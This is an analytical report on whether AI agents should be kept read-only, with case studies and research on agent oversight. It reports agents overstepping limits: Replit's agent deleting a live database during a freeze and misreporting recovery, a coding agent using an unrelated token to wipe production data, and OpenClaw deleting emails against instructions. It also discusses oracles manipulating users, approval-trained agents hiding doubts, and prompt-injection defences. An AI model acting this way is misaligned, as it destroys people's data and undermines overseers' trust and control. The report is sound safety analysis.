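Leaks are different because an agent can leak data without authority to change anything. The programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, as Krebs on Security explains. An investigating agent usually needs the first two, since logs contain customers' details and text typed by strangers. A team that wants to prevent leaks therefore has to cut off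 the third, for example by blocking the agent's connections to unapproved addresses. It can also keep passwords and other secrets off the allowlist. Both measures are worthwhile, but a design can count as separated without them.

Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but a customer's medical history can't be made private again after a leak.

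Steps that are each permitted can add up to harm. Under the shop's restart rule, an agent that wrongly expects a restart to cure the slowness might restart replica 1, wait for it to recover, restart replica 2, and then begin again. Every restart meets the rule, yet the shop spends the afternoon with only one working replica. A limit of one restart an hour would stop this, but someone would have to foresee the problem to set it.

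Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends checking before an action, while it runs, and across a series of actions, because no single control catches every failure. The check across a series is the relevant one here. The executor's log makes it possible because it records all the restarts together, while a rule applied to one proposal covers only one restart.

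Separating observation from action introduces a new failure, which is delay. If the primary's disk starts failing at three in the morning, an agent with write authority might complete the failover within five minutes. In a separated design, the proposal might wait until an engineer wakes up, and the disk may fail completely before then. Treating failovers as low-risk actions that run without approval would remove the delay, but a mistaken diagnosis could then trigger one. A team has to choose between those two risks for each type of action, whether it sorts actions by a fixed rule or with a classifier.

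### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from requests in ordinary language. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying the agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

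Lemkin's agent had write access to the live database, and the freeze didn't revoke that access. A credential that could only read the live data would have prevented the deletion, as predicted in the table. The agent still needed to write somewhere to build an app, and a separate development database would have allowed that.

Replit chose this solution. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. "Categorically" looks justified for direct deletions, because the agent can edit the development database but can't modify the production one, according to Replit's *Development and production*.

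The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. Deleting a table ordinarily deletes its records. So if the agent mistakenly deletes a table in development, the user could delete it from the live database by publishing, unless something in the publishing step catches the error. In the terms of the report's table, Replit has turned an accidental deletion into wrong advice that a human approves. That is an improvement, because the loss now also requires the user to miss the mistake, but "categorically" is too strong a word for it.

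### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, had a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

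The agent searched for a credential that would let it do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it was valid for everything in the Railway account. With one request, the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April.

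The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf.

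Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation or environment, so each one gives access to everything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts agree that a token created for web addresses could delete a production database.

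The agent was assigned work in staging, but it had authority over the whole Railway account because it could read the file that held the token. Separation would therefore have prevented the loss only if the team had enforced it thoroughly. A read-only account would not have stopped the deletion if the token had stayed on the disk. The deletion would have failed if the agent had been unable to read any write credential, or if the token had covered only web addresses. The case is as much privilege escalation as accidental deletion, and the table marks privilege escalation only as less likely.

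The agent deleted the volume despite Cursor's safety rules and the ones Crane had added for the project. When Crane asked why, it listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything. But the list does suggest that the rules were still in the model's input, in which case the model failed to follow them and compaction wasn't the cause. Crane concluded that system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) are "advisory, not enforcing".

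Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletion requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. This protects the data even if an agent finds a powerful token, provided someone notices within two days.

A fixed set of tools limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the system. Abdelwahab also says that an agent can't go rogue if it connects through Railway's newer service, which offers such a set, but that is too confident. The agent at PocketOS didn't use the safer routes that Railway had already built, and sent its request straight to the underlying interface.

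### The deleted inbox, February 2026

An AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, after she had asked it only for recommendations. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source and runs on the user's computer. She had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

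Yue's real inbox was much larger, and its contents triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. OpenClaw then deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down OpenClaw's processes.

This is Yue's own account, and PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* raises the possibility that none of it is real. The article calls it odd that she never sent "stop", the single word that is supposed to halt the agent. But the failure she describes is familiar from the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

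Yue had told the agent only to give advice, but it still had permission to delete her mail. A read-only credential, which many mail services offer to outside programs, would have prevented the loss. Compaction would still have removed her instruction, and the model might still have tried to delete the emails, but the mail service would have blocked it. Yue could then have deleted the emails herself where she agreed with the agent's advice.

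She learned little about this failure from the weeks of success on the test inbox, because the small inbox never triggered compaction. Testing the credential would have been more useful. If the mail service rejects a deletion in a small inbox because the agent lacks permission, it will reject one in a large inbox for the same reason.

After the incident, OpenClaw reported that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than an instruction in a conversation, but the model can still fail to follow it.

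## What the agent loses when it cannot act

A read-only credential would have protected Yue's inbox, but she would have had to do all the tidying herself. An agent without write access loses more than the ability to carry out the last step of a task. It can't test an explanation by changing something and watching what happens. It has to wait for people, and it may never find out whether its advice worked. It also struggles with work that consists of many small changes, such as programming. A team can make up for much of each loss without granting write access, though this usually takes extra time.

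### Learning by intervention

Suppose the online shop's checkout slows down again, at 14:00, just as the shop releases a new version of its checkout software and a marketing email brings in a rush of customers. Either event could produce the slow queries that fill the logs. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of them is the cause. The agent has no reason to favour either, so it gives each a probability of 50%. Reading more of the same logs doesn't help, because evidence equally likely under both explanations doesn't change the probabilities.

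A trial rollback can help distinguish the two explanations. The shop returns to the old version for ten minutes and watches the response times. Suppose the checkout has a 90% chance of recovering in that time if the release is the cause, and a 10% chance if the rush is the cause, since the rush might fade on its own. The first figure is below 100% because a bad release can leave damage that remains after the rollback.

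| Explanation | Before the trial | If the checkout recovers | If it stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new release | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| The rush of customers | 50% | 10% | 90% |

The figures follow from Bayes' rule, which weights each explanation by how well it predicted the result. The chance that the release is to blame and the checkout recovers is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that the rush is to blame and the checkout recovers is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the checkout recovers, the chance that the release is to blame is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

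The trial is informative only because the checkout was unlikely to recover by itself. If the rush had a 60% chance of fading within ten minutes, a recovery would raise the probability that the release caused the problem from 50% to just 60%.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's agent for investigating incidents, reports that the company's engineers reason in much the same way. In one class of incident, services suddenly rejected more requests, and the cause could be a failure elsewhere, a change in traffic, a software change or a badly formed request. A software change that coincided with the rise in rejections made that explanation more likely but didn't prove it. If rolling back the change then failed to restore service, the engineers became less confident that it was the only cause.

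A read-only agent can still learn from a rollback that someone else carries out. It proposes the trial, the executor runs it, and the agent reads the response times afterwards. The result is as informative as if the agent had run the command itself. Sometimes no trial is needed. If the shop had installed the release on only half its servers, the agent could compare the two halves during the same rush.

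The agent loses the freedom to run one trial after another without waiting for approval. Suppose one of the morning's eight releases is at fault. The agent can identify it in three trials by rolling back half of the remaining candidates each time. If each trial takes ten minutes, an agent with write authority needs 30 minutes. If an engineer also takes ten minutes to approve each trial, the search takes an hour. She could reduce this to 40 minutes by approving the whole search at the start, on the condition that the executor changes only those eight releases. But she would have to accept that any of them might be rolled back, and some rollbacks are dangerous, for example when a release has changed how the database stores orders.

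### Speed, and what Diviner achieves without acting

Approval delays matter most when the agent is quick and the change takes seconds. Diviner reaches a first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes and a final conclusion after about 15. If an engineer then takes 15 minutes to respond, waiting accounts for half the time to a decision.

Meta now recovers some of this time by launching Diviner earlier, on alerts too minor to open an incident for a human. In matched cases, these early investigations delivered their output first 95% of the time, with a median lead of about half an hour. Starting early is easier to justify for an agent that can't change anything, because a needless investigation uses some computing and a few queries, while a needless repair could cause an outage. Ghosh and colleagues measured when the output became available, but not whether it helped engineers fix anything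 sooner.

Diviner is an advice-only design. The software around the model removes the known tools for making changes. Some of the remaining tools are not strictly read-only, so the services that Diviner queries check permissions again. Engineers choose the repair and carry it out. Diviner has supported work on several thousand incidents in Meta's content ranking and recommendation systems.

The agent identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction, such as the right subsystem, in 60%. An AI judge scored each saved investigation by comparing it with the cause that engineers later established, and experts checked a sample of the judge's ratings. The scoring left out incidents without a reliable account of the cause, which may well include some of the hardest.

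Diviner found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network incidents but only 25% of those caused by experiments, in which a company gives some users a different version of a product. Ghosh and colleagues attribute Diviner's poor results in some categories largely to missing data. For experiments, Diviner needs a history of who received which version, and then checks that distinguish causation from correlation. Being able to switch an experiment off might help with those checks, but nobody has tested that with Diviner.

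In incidents where engineers used Diviner, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%), and estimated engineering effort before mitigation was about 15% lower. The interval is narrow because there were many incidents, but the comparison may still be biased because nobody assigned Diviner to incidents at random.

A difference in the mix of incidents could produce a figure like this by itself. Suppose easy incidents take 20 minutes to fix and hard ones take 200, whether or not anyone uses Diviner. If 80% of the incidents handled with Diviner are easy, but only 50% of those handled without it are, the average times are 56 and 110 minutes. Diviner would appear to save 49% of the time even though it had no effect. A tenfold difference between easy and hard incidents is plausible, since median mitigation times at Meta differ by more than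 that between and within types of cause.

Differences between teams could also affect the result. The 52% reduction comes from teams whose experts had written diagnostic instructions for Diviner, while teams without such instructions saw a reduction of roughly 0 to 10%. The instructions may make Diviner useful, but teams that write them may also have better monitoring and more staff, and would then fix problems faster anyway. The comparison could also understate Diviner's benefit if engineers turn to it mainly when they are stuck. Ghosh and colleagues therefore claim an association, not a causal effect. Meta could get better evidence of causation by choosing at random which incidents receive Diviner's findings immediately and which receive them after a delay.

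In one controlled test, the same Claude model investigated the same past incidents with and without Diviner's surrounding software. The software improved the score for identifying the exact cause by 11 percentage points. This is decent evidence that better tools and instructions improve diagnosis even when the agent has no write authority. The test didn't measure how much faster Meta would recover if Diviner could also make repairs, because no version of Diviner in the study could make them.

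### A medical agent that withholds its advice

In medicine, giving advice is often the action that needs authorisation. Google's g-AMIE interviews a patient by text chat but is not allowed to offer an individual diagnosis or treatment. It then writes a note for a physician with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician edits these and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

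Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians did the same job under the same restriction. One was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and independent physicians rated the outcome.

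| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Interviews that withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |

The raters also judged that the reviewing physicians made better decisions with g-AMIE's notes, with a score of 50.0% against 40.0% and 28.3% for the human groups, but half of the decisions in g-AMIE's cases still fell short. The reviewers' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%.

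Reviewing a g-AMIE case took around 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, so a physician could review about five cases in the time three consultations would take. The consultation times come from an earlier study of AMIE, so the saving is a rough estimate. Shorter notes might increase it, since Stutz and Harris (2025) report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that g-AMIE's wordiness lengthened the reviews. They also report that physicians found the work mentally demanding, and they warn against concluding that g-AMIE is better than clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working.

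g-AMIE differs most from a design built on credentials in that its restriction on advice didn't always hold. A second model screened every reply before the patient saw it, and could revise a reply up to three times if it detected individual advice. Raters judged 90.0% of interviews free of such advice and found possible advice in the rest. None of it was definite, and some was very mild, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one person rated each interview. When three raters labelled every turn of 100 older AMIE conversations for medical advice, their agreement was 80%, so people don't fully agree on what counts as advice.

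A credential couldn't have enforced this limit. A permission check can distinguish separate operations, such as sending a chat message and issuing a prescription, but not a question from a diagnosis when both are text in the same chat. Google therefore had to rely on a model's judgement. Credentials work well for the parts of medical care that are separate operations. If g-AMIE has no account on the prescribing system, it can't prescribe, however badly the second model performs.

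Google has since tried AMIE with real patients. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that AMIE interviewed 100 adults at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center before their appointments. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it for any of four safety reasons, but no conversation needed to be stopped. Zero stops among 100 patients is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators found its plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own physicians, but less practical and cost-effective. AMIE couldn't examine the patients or see their medical records.

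This study had no control group, and live supervision takes up the physician time that g-AMIE's delayed review is meant to save, so the time saving remains untested in a clinic. Google is continuing in this direction. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe research towards an "AI co-clinician" that would work under a physician's authority. AMIE has also held video consultations with patient actors, but Google still calls it a research system.

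### Correction from results

An agent that makes a change can check whether it worked and try something else if it didn't. In an advice-only design, the agent may never receive the result. Suppose the shop's engineer tries to restart a replica as recommended, gets an error, and fixes the problem another way. Unless she reports this, the agent may make its next recommendation as if the restart had succeeded. A propose-and-execute design largely solves this, because the executor can return the outcome and any error message to the agent. The agent needs only read access to receive them and check the metrics again.

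Agents can also learn from results more slowly, across incidents. After each incident, Meta's software compares Diviner's investigation with the cause that engineers established. When the same gap keeps appearing, the software drafts a change to Diviner's instructions, tests it on past incidents and sends it to the responsible engineer for approval. Updated instructions scored 20 to 40% higher afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues caution that few incidents have occurred since, so the improvement may not last.

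The value of acting and then correcting depends on how good agents are at repairs. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 by putting agents in charge of live copies of three web applications. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) The agents could restart services, roll back releases and change code, but they were gated, meaning that software checked each change against a policy first. About 60 faults arrived over an hour, with around six active at once. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and the agents got a turn every two minutes.

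The ten methods found far more faults than they repaired. Keep-agent, the best at diagnosis, correctly located 49.1% of faults but repaired 1.7%. So in at least 47% of cases it identified the cause but failed to repair the fault, and in 34% it located the fault but took no action on the affected service. The highest repair rate was 2.4%, from a fixed table of rules with no AI model. The best method with a language model repaired 2.3%.

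When agents did act, they usually identified the right service but chose the wrong remedy. For one faulty release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, identified the affected service and then tried two configuration changes that did nothing. The policy check rejected its next attempt. Correcting itself from these results, the agent reached the right repair, a rollback, at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

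Some methods left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. One of them, an agent that made a single plan each turn, increased failed or slow traffic by about 50% compared with a run without repairs. Other methods reduced it by up to 23%.

SRE-Marathon's low repair rates probably understate what is lost when agents have no write authority, because the test is deliberately harsh. Successful repairs took a median of 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the method, which is longer than many of the faults lasted. Tian and colleagues also chose cheap models over the most capable ones. When they gave one of the agents only five faults and left each in place until the end, it repaired 50%, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Other conditions changed as well, so the lighter load may not explain the whole difference. They also cite SREGym, a benchmark with one fault at a time, where leading agents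 fix up to 78.5%.

An agent restricted to recommendations therefore probably loses most on isolated, familiar faults, which it could have fixed. These are also the easiest to handle in a separated design, because a team can write a rule for a routine rollback and let the executor run it. When many faults overlap, the agent loses less from being unable to act, but its reviewer has a harder job. As faults accumulated in SRE-Marathon, one agent went from about 4 incident reports per turn to more than 35, and an engineer who had to read them all would soon fall behind.

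### When the planner cannot see the results

Some designs keep results away from the model that makes decisions, because results may contain planted instructions. CaMeL, from 2025, is the best-known example. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but can't call tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

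Suppose the engineer asks CaMeL to find the failing server in a log and email the server's name to a colleague. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the log, uses the quarantined model to extract the name and emails it to the colleague. An attacker who planted "send this to me instead" in the log can't change the recipient, because the privileged model never reads the log. But the attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong name.

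The program that runs the plan is similar to an executor. But CaMeL separates planning from reading, while the other designs in this report separate reading from making changes, and a team could use both.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with what *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls "comparable task performance". That suggests only a modest drop in performance on the benchmark's tasks, but "comparable" could still mean a noticeable number of failures.

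Some failures happen because CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before any tool has returned anything. It needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the format from the output itself. The standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo don't include this information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, found that both the original and the extended version needed it to complete tasks at a reasonable rate. Developers only have to add it once for each set of tools, so fixing this problem takes little work.

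A description of the format doesn't show the planner what the output will contain. That hardly matters for a predictable task such as paying an invoice. In an incident, the next query usually depends on the last answer, so a planner that can't read the answer has to write a branch for every possibility beforehand. CaMeL's approach is therefore likely to limit an agent more in open-ended investigations than in office tasks that follow a known routine.

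### Tasks made of many small changes

Programming looks like the worst case for an agent that can't make changes. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. If it makes 60 edits and runs 40 tests in an hour, and an engineer takes 20 seconds to approve each action, the approvals take her 33 minutes. She probably wouldn't read the last ones carefully.

In practice, a programming agent loses little when it cannot act, because code is easy to copy. The agent works on its own copy, where its edits affect nobody else and so count as observation under the report's definition. It can run the tests any number of times, provided they don't touch outside systems, and then submit one proposal to merge the finished change. The staged file system YoloFS works on the same principle, without reducing agents' success on routine tasks. Even SRE-Marathon, which lets agents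 repair live systems, separates its coding tools this way, with one to edit a separate copy of the code, another to build it, and only a third to deploy the result.

Working on a copy has two weaknesses. The engineer reviews one large change instead of a hundred small ones, and a mistake may be harder to spot among 2,000 new lines. Tests on a copy can also miss faults that appear only in live use. Tian and colleagues used such faults to build SRE-Marathon, in which every faulty code change passes the affected service's own unit tests and then fails when real requests arrive.

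Other work is just as repetitive but can't be done on a copy. Tuning a busy database may take dozens of small adjustments, each of which depends on how the last one affected real customers' queries. A team could let the executor change one setting by up to 5% at a time, within fixed limits, and automatically reverse the change if response times rise. The agent could then work at nearly full speed. But, as with any action in the low-risk lane, this would depend on the team having chosen those limits well.

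## The argument over AI that only advises

Well before anyone could buy an AI agent, researchers were debating whether a powerful AI should only give advice. They meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this debate was a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The worst case they considered was human extinction. Their arguments are still relevant to an agent that recommends a failover, because they concern what can go wrong when people act on advice they can't fully check.

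### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in May 2012. He did so in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the risks of AGI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. Put as premises, his case is:

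1. Planning software first calculates which action would score best on some measure, given the data it has.
2. Programmers can write the next step so that it summarises the result for a user instead of executing the action.
3. Software built this way isn't maximising anything through its summary, so there is no reason to expect the summary to deceive.
4. An AGI built this way would therefore be far safer than one that executes its plans, and still extraordinarily useful.

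Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied the same year, attacking premise 3 by asking how anyone would program the summary. A superhuman plan may be too complicated to show in full. Even justifying a move by the chess computer Deep Blue would require a tree of billions of possible continuations. The software therefore has to select what to explain, and its programmers need a rule for scoring explanations. If the rule rewards accurate beliefs in the user, the software can score well by steering events until they match its predictions. If it rewards good outcomes, a useful false explanation can score higher than a true one. For instance, the shop's agent might exaggerate the primary's disk errors to make the engineer more likely to approve the failover.

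This is a strong objection to an adviser that searches for the explanation with the best effect. It has little force against Google Maps, which displays every route in the same fixed way. A proposal with fixed fields falls between the two, because the executor can check the target and the current state, but the model writes the reason in its own words.

Language models have also weakened premise 2. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to AGI, such as a "black box" emulation of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Language models have a similar problem. One network writes the plan, the explanation and the tool call, so programmers can't keep the code that plans and replace the code that acts. A team can still make the tool call fail by withholding the credential, but that doesn't make the explanation honest.

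### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Karnofsky thought the paper assumed too much, because its oracle was an agent "trapped in a box" with goals that its users had to contain, whereas his tool had no goals.

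The pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists several dangers of oracle AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, drawing on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even if an oracle works perfectly, its owner could misuse the power it provides.

An oracle can do harm this way without hostility. Suppose the shop's engineer asks it whether there will be an outage this afternoon. If it answers no, she leaves the system alone, and the answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it answers yes, she moves traffic around in a hurry, and the answer has an 80% chance of being right. An oracle that picks the answer most likely to come true will answer yes, which raises the chance of an outage from 30% to 80%.

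*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) argues that most oracles would have an incentive to manipulate people through their answers, and offers two designs that should remove it. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. Developers train it by hiding some answers at random and rewarding it only for the accuracy of the hidden ones. It would tell the engineer to expect no outage, because that is the more likely result if nobody reacts to the answer. A low-bandwidth oracle can return only a little information, such as one choice from a short list, which leaves it little room to manipulate anyone.

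The counterfactual oracle forecasts what will happen if an engineer does nothing, which is usually what she wants to know. It is less useful when she wants to know how an intervention will turn out. Both designs also assume that the oracle pursues the reward its developers set. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a system can learn a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

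### Whether agents win economically

Gwern's essay argues that AIs that only advise will lose to agents for economic reasons. People want results more than advice, just as a driver wants to reach her destination more than she wants good directions. And if a human must approve each step, that limits how much a better AI can speed up the whole process, a consequence of Amdahl's law.

As an agent gets faster, dropping the human review speeds up the process by a larger factor. Suppose an agent needs 15 minutes to diagnose an incident and an engineer needs another 15 to respond. Removing the engineer's step would make the process twice as fast. If a newer agent needs only 1.5 minutes, removing that step would cut the total from 16.5 minutes to 1.5, making the process eleven times as fast.

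Human review may also stop adding value. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work made its diagnosis worse in about a fifth of scenarios.

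Chess suits the argument especially well, because a lost game does little harm and everyone can see who won. Elsewhere, a single bad action can cost far more than a review. If a review costs £10 in staff time and delay, and a harmful change costs £20,000, the review pays for itself if it stops at least one harmful change in every 2,000 proposals. The economic argument therefore implies that companies will drop review first for reversible actions that can do little damage. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption of agents in some fields. A company may still drop a review too early if other people bear part of the loss, as the customers of PocketOS's rental firms did.

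The argument also concerns the delay of waiting for a human, which separation doesn't always require. An executor can check a restart against a rule in a fraction of a second, so a company that gives the agent the credential instead gains almost no speed, though it avoids the work of writing and maintaining the rules. Yudkowsky made a related point against Karnofsky's claim that most software already works as a tool, noting that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval. Those are fixed programs acting within narrow limits, so they show that people readily automate action, but not that people need to give authority to the part of a system that plans.

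### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Gwern's second, more ambitious argument is that an AI that acts will also be better at the adviser's own job of understanding and predicting. The short proof is that an agent can do everything a tool can, and can also act when acting helps and refrain when it doesn't. The best agent therefore performs at least as well as the best tool.

Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof describes the best possible agent, but a company has to choose among existing agents, which don't always meet this condition. Some of the agents in SRE-Marathon left users worse off than if they had done nothing.

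The argument's second claim, that systems learn faster when they can choose what to examine, has better evidence. Suppose a system has to find the level of memory use at which a server starts to fail, to within 0.1% of the range. It needs roughly 1,000 examples if they are random, but only about ten if it can choose each one, because each choice halves the remaining range. Gwern collects many similar results, including image classifiers that concentrate on the informative parts of a picture and training methods that select the most useful data.

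But "action" is very broad in these examples. A model that chooses which part of a picture to examine, or which of last month's logs to read next, changes nothing outside its own workspace, so under the report's definition it is observing. The learner needs write authority only if it has to create the example, say by pushing a live server to 90% of its memory to see whether it fails.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. That supports Gwern's claim that a system can learn things by acting that it can't learn from records of human play. But AlphaGo played all those practice games on a simulated board. A company could likewise train an incident agent on simulated outages and then deploy it with a read-only credential. The agent would miss some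 of what it could learn by acting on real systems where no simulation is good enough, as with faults that appear only under real traffic.

So the capability argument is a weak reason for a company to give an agent write access to a live system. It is a much better reason to train the agent by rewarding it for results, and such training may produce a system with goals.

### Lacking authority and lacking goals

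A system lacks write authority if no credential it can reach would let it change anything. It lacks goals, in the sense that matters in this debate, if it doesn't choose its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. A system can lack one without lacking the other.

| | Chooses outputs for their effects | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Has write authority** | A coding agent working towards a finished feature | An executor that checks fields and runs commands |
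| **Has no write authority** | An oracle that gives the forecast likeliest to come true once people react | Google Maps |

Revoking a credential changes what a system can do, but not what it is rewarded for. For example, two diagnostic agents could have identical read-only accounts. Their developers might reward one when its diagnosis matches the cause that engineers later establish, which is how Meta scores Diviner, and the other when an engineer approves its proposal. The second agent could learn to leave out its doubts, which no permission check would detect.

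*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. A tired reviewer approves quickly, and the developers count her approval as a success. Training on such approvals then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, drawing on studies in which people preferred models that flattered them rather than on observations of an incident agent changing in this way.

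Developers can't get a system without goals just by deciding to build one. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that planned to have a person solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. An AI without write authority could carry out such a plan if it persuaded someone to help. Gwern adds that GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents because people with goals had written much of that text.

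Withholding authority still limits what a system with goals can achieve, because a persuasive proposal can't expand the list of operations the executor is allowed to perform. A system without goals can also do harm, such as when a route planner mistakenly sends a driver down a closed road. A team that wants protection against both error and manipulation has to examine how the agent was trained and what it is allowed to act on.

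### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI without goals, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by estimating how probable each answer is given those theories. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author and a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

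Scientist AI would differ from a language model in how it treats what people write. Suppose the shop's chat history includes a message from an engineer at the end of a long shift saying "the failover is safe." A model that learns by imitation becomes more likely to write such sentences. Scientist AI should treat the message as an event that needs explaining. The engineer may have written it because she had checked the replica, or because she wanted to go home. Scientist AI should separately estimate the probability that the failover is safe.

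Bengio and colleagues add safeguards in case goals emerge anyway. Scientist AI's training objective wouldn't depend on its interactions with the real world, so it couldn't improve its score by changing the world. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence, much as the counterfactual oracle answers as if no one will read its answer. A second copy of Scientist AI could block answers that would themselves influence events, such as a forecast that might change the result of an election.

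They foresee three uses for Scientist AI: speeding up scientific research, helping people build more capable AI safely, and checking the actions of agents. To check a proposed action, it would estimate the probability of various kinds of harm and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit set by people. In a propose-and-execute design, that estimate could replace or supplement the executor's fixed rules. It might catch the restart of the wrong replica, which the shop's rule allowed.

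The paper calls the system "safe by design", but it describes a research plan and doesn't test a finished system. The paper argues that Scientist AI should become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on how close training gets in practice. A system that is right about ordinary incidents could still be badly wrong about an unusual one.

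An obvious objection, from Gwern's capability argument, is that a system that never acts can't run experiments. Bengio and colleagues answer that its predictions can be used to design experiments, which people can then carry out. The read-only agent did this when it proposed a trial rollback, but the trial had to wait until someone could run it.

It is harder to keep other people from turning Scientist AI into an agent. A few lines of ordinary code could query it for the command most likely to restore the checkout, run that command, feed back the result and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal even though the predictor inside it had none. So whether a system has goals depends partly on how people use the predictor, which its designers don't control.

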